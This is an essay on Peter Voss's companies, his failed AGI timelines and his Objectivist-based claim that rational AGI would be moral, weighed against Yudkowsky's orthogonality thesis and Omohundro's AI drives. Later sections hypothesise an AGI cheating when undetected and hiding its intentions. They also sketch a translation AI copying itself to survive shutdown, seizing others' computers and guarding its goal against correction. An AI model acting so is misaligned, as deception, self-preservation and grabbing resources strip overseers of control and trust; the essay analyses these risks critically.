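# Peter Voss and the argument that a rational AGI would be benign

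## Peter Voss, Adaptive AI and the early debate over AGI

Peter Voss is an electronics engineer and software entrepreneur who has worked for more than twenty years on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason across subjects as a person can, instead of doing only the one task its makers built it for. He founded Adaptive AI Inc., or a2i2, to build one. Voss argues that a highly intelligent machine would tend to be rational and that a rational machine would tend to be moral, so it would treat people well without special work on its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, disagreed. He thought a machine could be extremely intelligent and still care nothing for people unless its designers made it care. Both men took seriously the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would soon surpass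 human ability.

### Career and companies

Voss comes from Germany and moved to South Africa at the age of 12. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Peter Voss*, he started as a production electrician on diesel generating sets and worked his way up to designing large static inverters. In 1979 he set up a firm that built microprocessor-controlled systems for industry, and in 1982 a second one that sold complete computer systems to medium-sized businesses. The second firm's big success was a package for enterprise resource planning, which companies use to run their accounts, purchasing and supply chain. The firm had a staff of 400 when it went public in 1987. It listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in its 2014 announcement of an interview with him. Voss sold his interest in 1992 or 1993, depending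 on the biography, and moved to the United States in 1995.

Voss spent the money and time reading about cognitive science, psychology and the theory of knowledge. He also became an Extropian, adopting a transhumanist philosophy that looks to technology to overcome the limits of human life. He took up calorie restriction and cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them. The Lifeboat Foundation describes him as mainly sympathetic to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, in which his belief in moral machines is rooted. Objectivism holds that each person's own life is the standard of value and that rationality is the chief virtue.

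Biographies disagree about when Adaptive AI began. IEET gives 2001, while the Lifeboat Foundation says Voss ran the company from 2002 to 2017. *About Peter Voss*, a profile on the podcast host Podbean, gives December 2001. That date is probably right and would explain the disagreement, since nearly all of the company's early work would have taken place in 2002. The company was active by August 2002, when Voss (2002) described a prototype under development there in *Essentials of general intelligence*.

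The company completed its first engine in 2008, and Voss launched Smart Action Company to sell it as automation for call centres (Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* gives 2009 as the founding year). In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss explained that selling the product had helped to validate his approach but had also shifted the whole company's focus to its customers' particular problems: "Our AGI research was essentially halted." He left Smart Action in 2013 and started AGI Innovations to resume the research (the Lifeboat Foundation dates the new company to 2013, and Futurism to early 2014). AGI Innovations began with a 30-month project to turn the earlier results into a next-generation prototype.

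That work led to Aigo, a conversational assistant, and in 2017 to a company of the same name, which Voss still leads. When he appeared on InTechnology, an Intel podcast, the host named the retailer 1-800-Flowers among Aigo's users. Smart Action continued separately, and Capacity (2024) announced that it had bought the business. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), the notice for a talk Voss gave on 20 February 2026, contains the most recent description of his engine. It describes Aigo as a "proto-AGI" that the company is still upgrading to human level.

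### Who coined "AGI"

In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Revolutionizing AI* (2025), Voss says he and two other people coined the term "AGI" in 2002. The foundation's biography of him gives the year as 2001.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a collection on thinking machines with Cassio Pennachin. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credited Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, with suggesting the term "AGI", and did not mention Voss. He was less sure in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, saying that either Legg or Voss had proposed it in a private email discussion and that perhaps both think they invented it. Both times he acknowledged that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article.

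So Voss was not the first to use the term. He plausibly had a part in the second coinage, the one that caught on, and there is some written evidence for this. The chapter he wrote for Goertzel's book, which he posted in August 2002, already uses both the phrase and the abbreviation throughout. Legg co-wrote one of its sections. The chapter was printed in 2007 as *Essentials of General Intelligence* (Voss, 2007).

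### Learning instead of programming

In the 2002 chapter, Voss defines intelligence as an entity's ability to achieve goals. More intelligent entities can cope with more complex and novel situations. He defines general intelligence as the set of basic skills, not specific to any subject, that allow a system to acquire knowledge and abilities in a wide range of subjects. He sets three conditions on how the system must learn.

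- Autonomous: the system learns from exposure to sense data and from its own experiments.
- Goal-directed: it selects what to learn according to its goals. These may be hard-wired, come from outside, or be of the system's own making.
- Adaptive: what it learns accumulates, and changes as its goals and surroundings change.

In a lecture given in Florida on 10 December 2005 and published in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues, 2006), Voss argued that how much a system already knows hardly matters, since a dictionary contains plenty of knowledge and has no intelligence. Conventional AI, in his account, resembles the dictionary. Programmers supply the knowledge and rules for one domain, and the program breaks when it meets something they did not foresee. An AGI would learn a lesson once or twice and then generalise. It would also interpret rules in context,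 just as a person who learns never to hurt anyone understands without further instruction that an attack changes the situation.

Voss admitted that making a system more general can weaken its performance at a specific task. If IBM's designers had also made Deep Blue learn languages, direct airline traffic and diagnose illness, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion. He thought generality was worth this loss because engineers would have to solve the problem of learning only once, whereas with conventional AI they had to start again for every application.

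The 2002 prototype ran on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. Voss was aiming for roughly the intelligence of an animal and left language and logic for later because he thought they were elaborations of the same pattern processing. He proposed to test the system in simple two-dimensional worlds. In one test it would watch over a building and learn to tell normal conditions from minor and serious trouble. In another it would move an "eye" on spoken command and name the objects it saw, and in a third it would explore a maze. Voss conceded that other programs had already done all of this, but he thought it significant that one system would do all three without being programmed for any of them.

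That is a fair test of flexibility at a small scale. It is weak evidence for the much larger claim that human-level thought needs only modest additions, which Voss supported mainly by analogy with the small genetic and evolutionary distance between people and other higher animals. He was also very confident that other researchers were taking the wrong approach. In what he called a caricature, he wrote that 80% of AI researchers do not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest think human-level AI is impossible or very distant, 80% of those left work on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of the remainder have a poor conceptual framework. These figures leave about one researcher in 600.

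### Seed AI and the "firm take-off"

A system that can learn anything can in principle learn to program, and so to modify itself. An AI that understands and improves its own design is called a seed AI, a term Yudkowsky had used in the title of a 2001 work. Voss divided the process into two phases. In the first phase, programmers code the basic skills the system uses to acquire a large body of knowledge. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

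In his 2005 lecture, Voss said that an AGI would at some point become "ready to learn", a term he took from developmental psychology for the stage at which a child knows enough to study alone. It would then read, get better at reading, and eventually become a good programmer. Voss observed that people improve themselves too, but they don't have the blueprints of their own brains, whereas an AGI would have its own. For the same reason, he expected powerful AGI to arrive well before any serious enhancement of human intelligence.

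Voss proposed that such a machine would pass human ability in a "firm take-off" lasting months. Some people at the time spoke of a "hard take-off", in which a seed AI transforms itself within 24 hours, while others expected it to take 20 to 50 years. Voss allowed for some delay, because someone has to build and install new hardware and redesigning a system takes time, but he did not think this would give society or the law enough time to adapt. He also did not think anyone could stop the take-off, because too many people around the world already had the essential knowledge.

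The idea of such a feedback loop predates both men's work. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine from the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Bailey (2007) writes that Yudkowsky traced it to the mathematician I. J. Good. In Yudkowsky's account, intelligence produces technology, and if that technology improves intelligence, the process feeds itself. He added that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

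But how fast a machine improves would not depend only on how fast it thinks. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for slow experiments, and Voss's estimate of months depends on these obstacles staying small. He said at the start of the lecture that he would make controversial statements without having room to support them, and he gave no calculation for this one.

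### The forecasts

Voss told the Florida audience that he was convinced AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and that his company projected three to six, which meant between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011. He argued that the necessary pieces already existed and no fundamental technology remained to be invented. Bailey reports that at the 2007 summit Voss said developers would produce such AIs "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five, which moved the likely date to 2012 and the outer limit to September 2017. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also an optimist, told the same meeting that he expected them before 2030.

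Voss's predicted dates passed without human-level AI. In 2008, when his window of three to six years opened, Adaptive AI had a call-centre product, and by the 2014 announcement IEET was referring to his "[revised] optimism and timeline". In September 2017 he had an AI assistant. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* points out that there is no universally accepted test for AGI, which makes many claims about it hard to check. This one can be checked, because Voss's own company was still describing human level as a target in 2026. He does not consider other people's systems to be AGI either. In FindTube's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, a summary of an interview, he asks for three abilities: learning in real time from little data, forming abstract concepts unaided, and thinking about one's own thinking. He says large language models lack all three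 and are an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI.

In Voss's defence, research at his company did stop for some years, and he had written in 2002 that scaling a prototype up to human level would take very substantial resources. The $4 million of 2014 was not much for that purpose. But in the same 2002 chapter he also warned that commercial considerations can hijack an AGI project, so he had foreseen the danger and still left no room for it in his timetable. His 2007 forecast was also about the field as a whole, so one firm's troubles cannot explain why it failed. In the Florida lecture, Voss had blamed AI's bad reputation on researchers who, some fifty years earlier, had promised to solve the problem in five or ten years.

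Being wrong about a date doesn't refute Voss's view of what an AGI would be like, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on his confidence where he offers little else to support a claim.

### Friendly AI, and why the dates mattered

The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existed to make sure that the first smarter-than-human AI would be good for people. It called its programme Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for getting AI systems to benefit people and not harm them, once those systems are advanced enough to make real-world plans to pursue goals. The friendliness had to last as the AI improved itself far beyond its makers. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying limited or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI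 by force, so its makers had to design its goals well from the start.

Yudkowsky did not want to fix his own morality permanently in the machine. Ideally, he wrote, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. In 2007 he asked the summit to imagine an AI with the values of the ancient Greeks, who kept slaves. Voss also hoped for a machine with better moral judgement than its builders, but he thought this would come with rationality, while Yudkowsky thought designers had to work out how to produce it. The two sides knew each other's work well. Voss wrote an essay about the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, and he made his forecast at the institute's own summit.

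Someone who accepted both Yudkowsky's programme and Voss's timetable in 2005 would have expected AGI within three to six years, a take-off lasting months, and no way to withdraw the technology. Researchers would then have had to solve the safety problem before anyone finished building AGI. If they seemed unlikely to manage it in time, a developer who took the danger seriously would have had to stop building.

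Voss went on building AGI. He thought delay would also do harm. He worried about what small groups might do with biotechnology and nanotechnology, and saw AGI as the quickest protection. At the summit he asked the audience to picture AIs equal to 100,000 scientists with doctorates, working around the clock on ageing. These are reasons for speed only if AGI is likely to be benign. There would be so little time to correct a mistake that his case for going ahead depended heavily on the claim that reason would make AGI benign.

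## Voss's case that rationality makes an AGI moral

Voss (2006), in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence for Legal Rights and Obligations*, the printed version of his Florida lecture, gave several reasons for expecting AGI to be benign. They appear in different places, among remarks on the law and on daily life with AGI, but together they make one argument:

1. People do much of their wrong because they fail to foresee what their actions will lead to.
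2. An AGI would foresee consequences better, both those of its own actions and those of ours.
3. It would also lack the survival instincts that evolution gave people and that often make them behave badly.
4. Honesty, integrity and many other virtues are by-products of rationality, so a highly rational machine would have them.
5. An AGI with a mind of its own may therefore well be benign. People have more to fear from an AGI that is purely a tool, because a tool is only as moral as the person using it.

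Voss remarked that people rarely ask which they should fear more, an obedient AGI or an independent one. He was right that a perfectly obedient AGI would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, and that point doesn't depend on a theory of machine morality. But an independent AGI might still be worse, and Voss needs his claims about foresight, instincts and virtue to rule that out.

Voss also made an exception that weakens his argument. He said it would make a big difference whether his own company or the military built the first AGI, since a machine designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people in their daily lives. But the military machine could be just as rational as the civilian one. If the two would behave differently, it must be because their designers gave them different purposes, so rationality alone is not enough to make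 an AGI moral.

### Foresight and wrongdoing

Voss gave war as an example of poor foresight. He said that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but that people make short-term decisions that have the opposite result. In Agiledrop's *What's missing in today's artificial intelligence*, he later blamed many everyday human mistakes on careless thinking, too little data and emotional reactions, and said that a clear-thinking AI would avoid all of these.

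Voss's argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone ultimately wants the same thing. If that is true, wrongdoing is a mistake about means, and more intelligence should correct it. A government that expects a short war and gets a long one has made this kind of mistake, but a burglar who plans carefully and gets away with it has not. He knows what the burglary will do to his victim and prefers his own gain, so better foresight would only make him more effective.

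There is some evidence that intelligence and morality go together. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung describes the intuition that, other things being equal, a smarter person should reason and learn better, including about moral questions. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Two other exceptions were Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates in physics who supported Hitler from the 1920s. The regime also drove out many leading scientists because they were Jewish, which gave them reasons to oppose it that had nothing to do with intelligence.

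The blogger Bayesian Investor cites the treatment of factory-farmed chickens as evidence against this view. Most people seem to know about the ethical concerns, but cost seems to decide what they do. The blogger has the impression that greater intelligence does not make people treat animals more ethically, while greater wealth does so weakly. The point about wealth partly supports Voss, who told his audience that societies become more benevolent as they grow richer and meet their basic needs. He expected AGI to do this for everyone. But that would be an effect of cheap goods on people, and it does not show how the machine itself would behave.

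Voss's claim that an AGI would foresee consequences better is easier to accept, at least in the long run. On InTechnology he called human rational thinking an "evolutionary afterthought" and said a machine could do much better once its makers had taught it to think critically and avoid fallacies. In the lecture, however, he said a new AGI would be extremely naive in some ways. It would not have gone to kindergarten, played with friends or had its dog die, and in many ways it would be "just a child". A machine has to know a good deal about people to foresee what an action will do to them. A machine that had just passed human ability at engineering could still be poor at this, and on Voss's own timetable it would have only months to learn.

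### A mind without survival instincts

In an August 2024 episode of The Troubadour Podcast, *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, Voss explained what he meant by survival instincts. He said an AGI would need "cognitive emotions" such as surprise, confusion and boredom, because thinking depends on them, but not the emotions that serve survival and reproduction, such as jealousy, hatred, lust and love. He said engineers had no reason to build in this second group, and that these emotions would make the machine think worse, as they do people. The AGI would still recognise them in others, much as a good psychologist recognises a patient's distress without feeling it.

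A machine that cannot feel jealousy or rage will presumably not do harm because of them, but Voss's list of emotions the machine would lack also includes love. Evolution gave people affection for their children, sympathy for strangers and a sense of guilt, which prevent a lot of harm that anger and greed would otherwise cause. Voss's machine would lack these motives for kindness too. Being able to read feelings it does not share would not necessarily make it kind, since a con man can do the same. Unless reason supplies a motive of its own, the machine would likely be indifferent.

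The podcast's host asked how anyone could have written the Declaration of Independence without a love of freedom. Voss replied that people should treat ethics as a science whose purpose is human flourishing. He argued that individual freedom follows from that purpose because people cannot flourish without it, and that a machine could reach this conclusion without loving anything. The host objected that people took thousands of years to discover that everyone deserves equal treatment, and that even Aristotle had not freed his slaves. Voss thought an AGI would have reached that conclusion much sooner, since people find new conclusions uncomfortable and some profited from slavery. He conceded that an AGI would not be omniscient and that people learn partly by trying things out, adding that he had once thought communism sounded reasonable.

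Voss was right that a reasoner can take an emotion into account without feeling it, and the host agreed that a man can work out a woman's right to an abortion without ever having been pregnant. But working out what people need is different from caring whether they get it.

### AGI as a moral adviser

Voss also expected AGI to make people more moral. In the lecture he imagined that everyone would have a "wise oracle", an assistant and friend that knew their deepest secrets and helped them think through their choices. When someone was about to lose their temper, it would whisper in their ear, asking whether this was smart. Voss thought people often behave better simply because they have stopped to consider the effects. He recommended James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, about a society in which technology has made lying abnormal.

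Voss presented the idea again at the 2007 Singularity Summit, in a talk called "Increased Intelligence, Improved Life". Bailey, reporting on it, wondered whether he could really ignore the suggestions of an assistant that smart. Voss had already gone further in 2005, when he expected people to rely on their AGI more and more, until they could no longer tell its decisions from their own. He welcomed this because they would also take on its rationality. But people who cannot tell the AGI's decisions from their own cannot notice a bad one, so the plan works only if the advice is good to begin with.

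Voss asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. He said he had not explored the question much, but had a strong sense that AGIs would make people more rational and moral. His later description of the assistant makes the question more pressing. On The Troubadour Podcast, he said that each user should own their assistant and control what it shares with others, and that it should serve the user's agenda, not a corporation's. He compared it to a little angel on the user's shoulder.

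A moral adviser and an obedient assistant would give the same advice to a father who regrets shouting at his children, but not to a swindler. An assistant that serves the swindler's agenda is the tool Voss said he feared more. If the assistant refuses to help him, it must be following some standard other than its owner's wishes, and Voss has to explain where that standard comes from.

### Rational ethics and Ayn Rand

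Voss says the standard comes from reason. He told the Florida audience that his claims about AGI drew on quite a bit of time he had spent, some years earlier, on whether a moral system could be based on rationality. He referred them to his essay *True Morality*, subtitled *Rational Principles for Optimal Living*. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists *Description versus Pre-scription* and *Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality* among his writings, and explains "optimal living" as making life as long and as good as possible. Voss discussed the subject in two interviews in 2014. *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) covered Rand, Bertrand Russell and the motivation of AGI. A month later, *Peter Voss [Part 2]* (Danaylov, 2014) covered rational ethics and whether higher intelligence can make people moral.

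Voss draws on Ayn Rand's philosophy. In "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand started from the idea that a value is something one acts to gain or keep. A being can have values only if it acts towards goals and the outcome makes a difference to it. Rand thought that the most basic alternative, on which all others depend, is existing or not existing, and that only living things face it because they have to act to stay alive. An organism's own life is therefore its standard of value, and things are good or bad for it depending on whether they sustain or threaten that life. Plants and animals pursue what they need automatically, but people have to work out what they need by thinking, so rationality is their chief virtue. The other virtues are ways of being rational; honesty, for example, is a refusal to fake reality.

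The Objectivist writer Craig Biddle concludes in *Loving Life* (2020) that morality is a matter of the factual requirements of human life and happiness, which people discover by reason, as they discover other causes and effects. He denies that morality comes from God, social convention or personal opinion.

On this view, virtue is a kind of self-interest. According to The Objective Standard's *Adopting Rational Virtues to Achieve Your Goals*, people who use reason discover that it is in their own interest to treat others justly, live among people who flourish and produce things that help them. The virtues do not require anyone to give up part of their life for somebody else's benefit.

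Voss adopts the idea that ethics is a matter of fact and that clear thinking is linked to virtue. He told The Troubadour Podcast that an AGI would come up with "very much objectivist principles" without Rand. But philosophers who have spent their lives on ethics have become utilitarians, Kantians or Aristotelians far more often than Objectivists. Voss can answer that people are not very good at logical thinking, but then the record of human reasoning cannot support his prediction either, and no AGI exists to test it on.

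Voss also changes the standard of value in Rand's ethics. Rand's standard is each agent's own life, but when Voss talks about AGI, he uses the flourishing of human beings, a group that does not include the AGI.

### What a machine would gain from virtue

To show that values depend on life, Rand imagined an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She concluded that it could not have values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

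Somebody could switch off or erase Voss's AGI. But Voss thought it very unlikely that AGIs would desire life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, because those desires come from evolution. For the same reason he saw little need for laws to protect them. In 2024 he added that they would not want to flourish themselves. For the purposes of Rand's argument, a machine that loses nothing when someone destroys it is in much the same position as one that nobody can destroy. Rand's reason for a person to be honest and just is that their own life will go better, and Voss's AGI does not have that reason.

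Voss could change his mind and say that an AGI would value its own existence, in which case Rand's ethics might apply to it. But the machine would then have a concern for survival, and it was supposed to be safe because it lacked one. Its needs would also be electricity and hardware, so a code of conduct based on them might look very different from one based on human needs. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who shared a panel with Voss at the 2007 summit, expected something like this. Bailey reports that Omohundro argued self-improving AIs would be ultra-rational economic agents with drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors for people. Omohundro proposed trying to teach them the highest human values, including love and compassion, whereas Voss would have left love out of the design.

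Voss makes human flourishing the starting point. When the podcast's host objected that somebody had to discover why flourishing matters, Voss answered that its importance was "the given". A machine with that goal would have good reason to respect people's freedom and avoid harming them. It would also not be making the kind of sacrifice that Rand condemned, since it would have no interests of its own to give up. But in this version of the argument, the goal makes the machine moral, and rationality only helps it find the means. A botanist who knows what roses need has no reason to water them unless he wants roses. If an AGI has no agenda until its designers give it one, as Voss believed, then they also have to give it this goal and get it right.

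### When honesty pays

If an AGI does have goals of its own and dealing with people helps it achieve them, it might be honest for the same reason as a shopkeeper, whose customers leave if they catch him cheating. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how far this reason supports honesty.

An agent deals with the same partner round after round. Honest dealing yields 1 per round, while cheating yields 5 once. With probability p, the partner detects the cheating and ends the dealings for good. Otherwise, they carry on as before. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values each round at 0.9 times the one before.

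- Permanent honesty is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
- A single cheat is worth 5 at once, plus the value of all the later rounds, which is 9, if the partner notices nothing. That makes 5 + 9(1 − p).

Honesty is the better choice only if 10 is more than 5 + 9(1 − p), which means that p, the partner's chance of catching the cheat, must be greater than 4/9, or about 44%.

An agent that looks further ahead has more reason to be honest, as Voss would expect. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest dealing is worth 100 to the agent, and a 5% chance of detection is enough to keep it honest. A swindler who ruins a good business for a quick profit is making the kind of mistake that Voss thought intelligence would correct.

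But if p is zero, cheating is better however patient the agent is. At the original discount factor of 0.9, honesty is then worth 10, cheating once is worth 14, and cheating in every round is worth 50. A betrayal worth more than 10 also beats honesty, even if the partner is certain to find out. And if the partner finds out but can't end the dealings or punish the agent, the agent loses nothing by being caught.

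An AGI far more capable than people could often be in this position, because it would be better than they are at hiding what it did and could foresee which cheats they would miss. For an agent that acts only from self-interest, the ability that Voss relies on favours honesty where people can catch it cheating and dishonesty where they can't.

### Honesty as a principle

An Objectivist would refuse to calculate the profit on each lie. Rand treated honesty as a principle, partly because nobody can foresee all the effects of a particular lie, so people need general rules for living over the long term. Lying also harms the liar. He has to protect his story from every fact that might expose it, he comes to depend on other people's ignorance, and he gets into the habit of evading facts himself. The Objective Standard makes the related point that Rand's virtues help keep a person's mind connected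 to reality. On this account, swindling does not serve the swindler's interests, even if nobody ever catches him.

This is a serious reply, and we can add it to the example by letting c be the harm that cheating does to the cheater's own mind. A single cheat is then worth 5 − c + 9(1 − p), so even when the partner has no chance of noticing, honesty is the better choice if c is greater than 4.

For people, c may well be that large. They forget what they told to whom, they fear discovery, and a habit of lying at work can spread to the rest of their lives. An AGI would have less trouble with most of this. Voss expects it to have a photographic memory, and he would leave out fear and the other survival emotions. The case for general rules also gets weaker as foresight improves, and superior foresight is one of the premises of his argument. Some case for rules would remain, since even an AGI would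 sometimes misjudge its chances, and one mistake could do it great harm. But this is only a reason for caution, and a cautious agent may still cheat when the odds are good enough.

Voss is right to call honesty a by-product of rationality, but only in the sense of honesty with oneself. An agent that acts on false beliefs will tend to fail at whatever it is trying to do, so a rational agent has good reason not to deceive itself. That does not give it a reason to tell others the truth, since a good poker player can bluff his opponents while knowing exactly which cards he holds.

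Voss might still say that people could catch a dishonest AGI. He told Agiledrop that people would come to trust an AI as they do an employee or a supplier, by starting it on small jobs and watching how it does, and that AIs could check one another's work. These checks would raise p, which has to reach only 4/9 in the example. But the checks would have to keep working as the machine became more intelligent than the people running them, and a dishonest agent would also want a good record on small jobs before taking on a large one.

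## The risk thinkers' case that intelligence does not bring kindness

Yudkowsky spoke at the same Florida meeting as Voss in 2005. In his lecture, published as *Creating a New Intelligent Species* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he mostly discussed what programmers would owe to the minds they made and said little about danger to people. But he relied on the premise, also central to his case about danger, that an AI has no nature of its own until its programmers give it one.

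Yudkowsky began with traits that all people share. The anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than 200 that appear in every known culture, including promises, mourning and attempts to heal the sick. We are so used to these traits that we expect to find them in any mind. Yudkowsky argued that every emotion depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and that such machinery does not arise by chance. If an adaptation needs six genes and each occurs in 10% of the population, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The genes therefore have to spread one at a time, which took natural selection millions of generations.

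A hug from someone we love feels pleasant because of how evolution wired the brain. Evolution could have connected the same signals to the areas involved in pain. Yudkowsky said that an AI's programmer would have to make this choice, and also decide which emotions the AI had, when it felt them and how strongly.

On this premise, an AGI would inherit no human instincts, so it would lack sympathy as well as the jealousy and hatred that Voss was glad to leave out. Yudkowsky did not want to copy human nature either, because he thought evolution had put "darkness" into our genes. But designers who leave out all human instincts have to put something in their place.

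A good upbringing would not be enough to make an AI kind. Yudkowsky pointed out that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when people treat her kindly needs an inborn mechanism that responds to kindness. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Bailey found that many researchers wanted to rear an AI like a human child. If Yudkowsky is right, they would first have to build an AI that responds to its upbringing as a child does.

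### The orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky set out the wider argument in 2016, after the economist Bryan Caplan asked why some people find one imagined disaster so much more frightening than others. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. An AI can harm people without hating them. Whatever its goal, it will usually find it useful to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it is nearly certain to win. Yudkowsky calls this instrumental convergence.
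3. AIs may gain ability very quickly, or become far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together, these claims make unfriendly AI a critical problem that someone has to solve.

His example is a machine that values only the number of paperclips in existence. It compares plans and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips, which could include turning the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips. More intelligence would help it find better plans, but would not give it a reason to value anything else.

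Yudkowsky's first claim includes the statement that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that recognising a duty brings a motive to act on it. If it were true, nobody could sincerely conclude that killing is wrong and be completely unmoved, but Yudkowsky thinks a machine could. Such a machine might know all of moral philosophy and use it only to convince its programmers that it was friendly.

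Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that it is false if taken literally, because some goals are incompatible with changes in intelligence. For example, a machine whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. But such exceptions don't help Voss, whose argument requires intelligence to rule out cruel and indifferent goals.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted the second claim. He rejected the third because he saw no reason to find such rapid gains plausible. He considered "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species, including ours, is automatically nice. He thought dangerous AIs were plausible only because governments would build some on purpose, and he found those AIs no scarier than the governments themselves.

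Caplan was right that the orthogonality thesis alone shows only what is possible. But by accepting the second claim, he granted that a machine with a goal as harmless as making paperclips would have reasons to harm people, even if no government intended it to.

Voss cannot answer Yudkowsky as Caplan did, because Caplan's main doubt was about speed and Voss himself expected AGI to pass human ability within months. Voss has to deny one of the first two claims, by arguing either that reason would give the machine good goals or that a machine with bad goals would not seek power and survival to achieve them.

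### How Yudkowsky and Voss changed places

Yudkowsky once held a view close to the one Voss later defended. On the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) stood by his proposal to "give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". In an exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind superintelligences.

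Bostrom objected that some very intelligent people are very wicked. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but thought that whether it would act on this knowledge was a separate question. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and link them to placing a high value on human survival.

Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He thought programmers should make an AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of values, because they would probably get the values wrong. For example, an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever but forbid them to change, even to relieve their boredom. He thought constraints on AI had about a 1% chance of leading to "paradise".

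Yudkowsky did not assume that a moral superintelligence would be good for people. When Bostrom said we would want to make sure that it was kind to us whether or not this was moral, Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it would be immoral. In a March 1999 message, he said that whether superintelligences would treat us well was a fifty-fifty coin flip. Voss faces the same difficulty, because even if reason leads every intelligent machine to the true morality, he still has to show that this morality puts human flourishing first.

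By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In a thread called *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he asked how a goal such as valuing diversity could get into an arbitrary piece of source code. He wrote that a goal of being friendly to humans would be there "because the programming team put it there". The next year he published his design for Friendly AI.

The question he asked in 2000 exposes a gap in his earlier position. An AI that looks for correct answers about what to do also needs code that makes it act on them. If the programmers write that code, they have given the AI a goal after all, and they can get it wrong like any other goal.

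Voss moved in the opposite direction. In *Controlling AI* (Voss, 1996), he wrote that major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology were "crucial" "before AI outsmarts us totally". He thought that if people could work out the purpose of their lives and how they determine values, they would have a chance of building AI that shared their purposes. He expected AI to have some preassigned goals. In *AI at all costs* (Voss, 1996), written two days later, he told another member of the list that anyone willing to sacrifice him to a "life-force" was extremely dangerous. Nine years later, in Florida, he described honesty and integrity as by-products of rationality.

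Voss may have come to think that he had made the ethical breakthrough himself, in *True Morality*, and that a rational machine would find the same principles. But in 1996 he talked about goals that designers would give the machine, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's current view.

The futurist Anders Sandberg (1996) was one of the few people on these lists who answered Voss by name. He replied the next day that it would be very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because a flexible system would probably change them. He thought self-evolving machines might drift towards the same purposes as living things if those purposes were stable under evolution. The machines would then converge on whatever purposes survive, and those need not be kind.

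Durant Schoon (2003), writing to two AI mailing lists, described Yudkowsky's view that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it could judge values competently. Schoon named Ben Goertzel and Voss as holding opposing views, but suggested that the dispute over Friendly AI might be about when to work on friendliness rather than whether to.

### Omohundro's four drives

Omohundro's argument at the 2007 summit implies that an AI without a survival instinct would protect itself anyway. Bailey lists the four drives Omohundro expected: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

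Suppose a library gives an AI the single goal of translating as many books as possible.

- Efficiency: the AI can translate more if it wastes less, so it redesigns itself to use less power and hardware.
- Self-preservation: it will translate nothing more if someone switches it off, so it stores copies of itself elsewhere.
- Acquisition: more computers mean more translations, so it tries to get them, including computers that other people are using.
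- Creativity: it looks for new methods, because one of them may work better.

This AI protects itself because it has a task to complete, even though it has no fear of death and no evolutionary past. Leaving out the survival instinct would therefore not make it indifferent to survival.

Omohundro thought such an AI would also protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The AI might expect to translate a million books if it keeps its present goal, and 600,000 if it adopts a better one that respects other people's property. It has to judge both futures by its present goal, so it keeps that goal. Sandberg had expected a flexible AI to change its goals, but this one has a strong reason not to.

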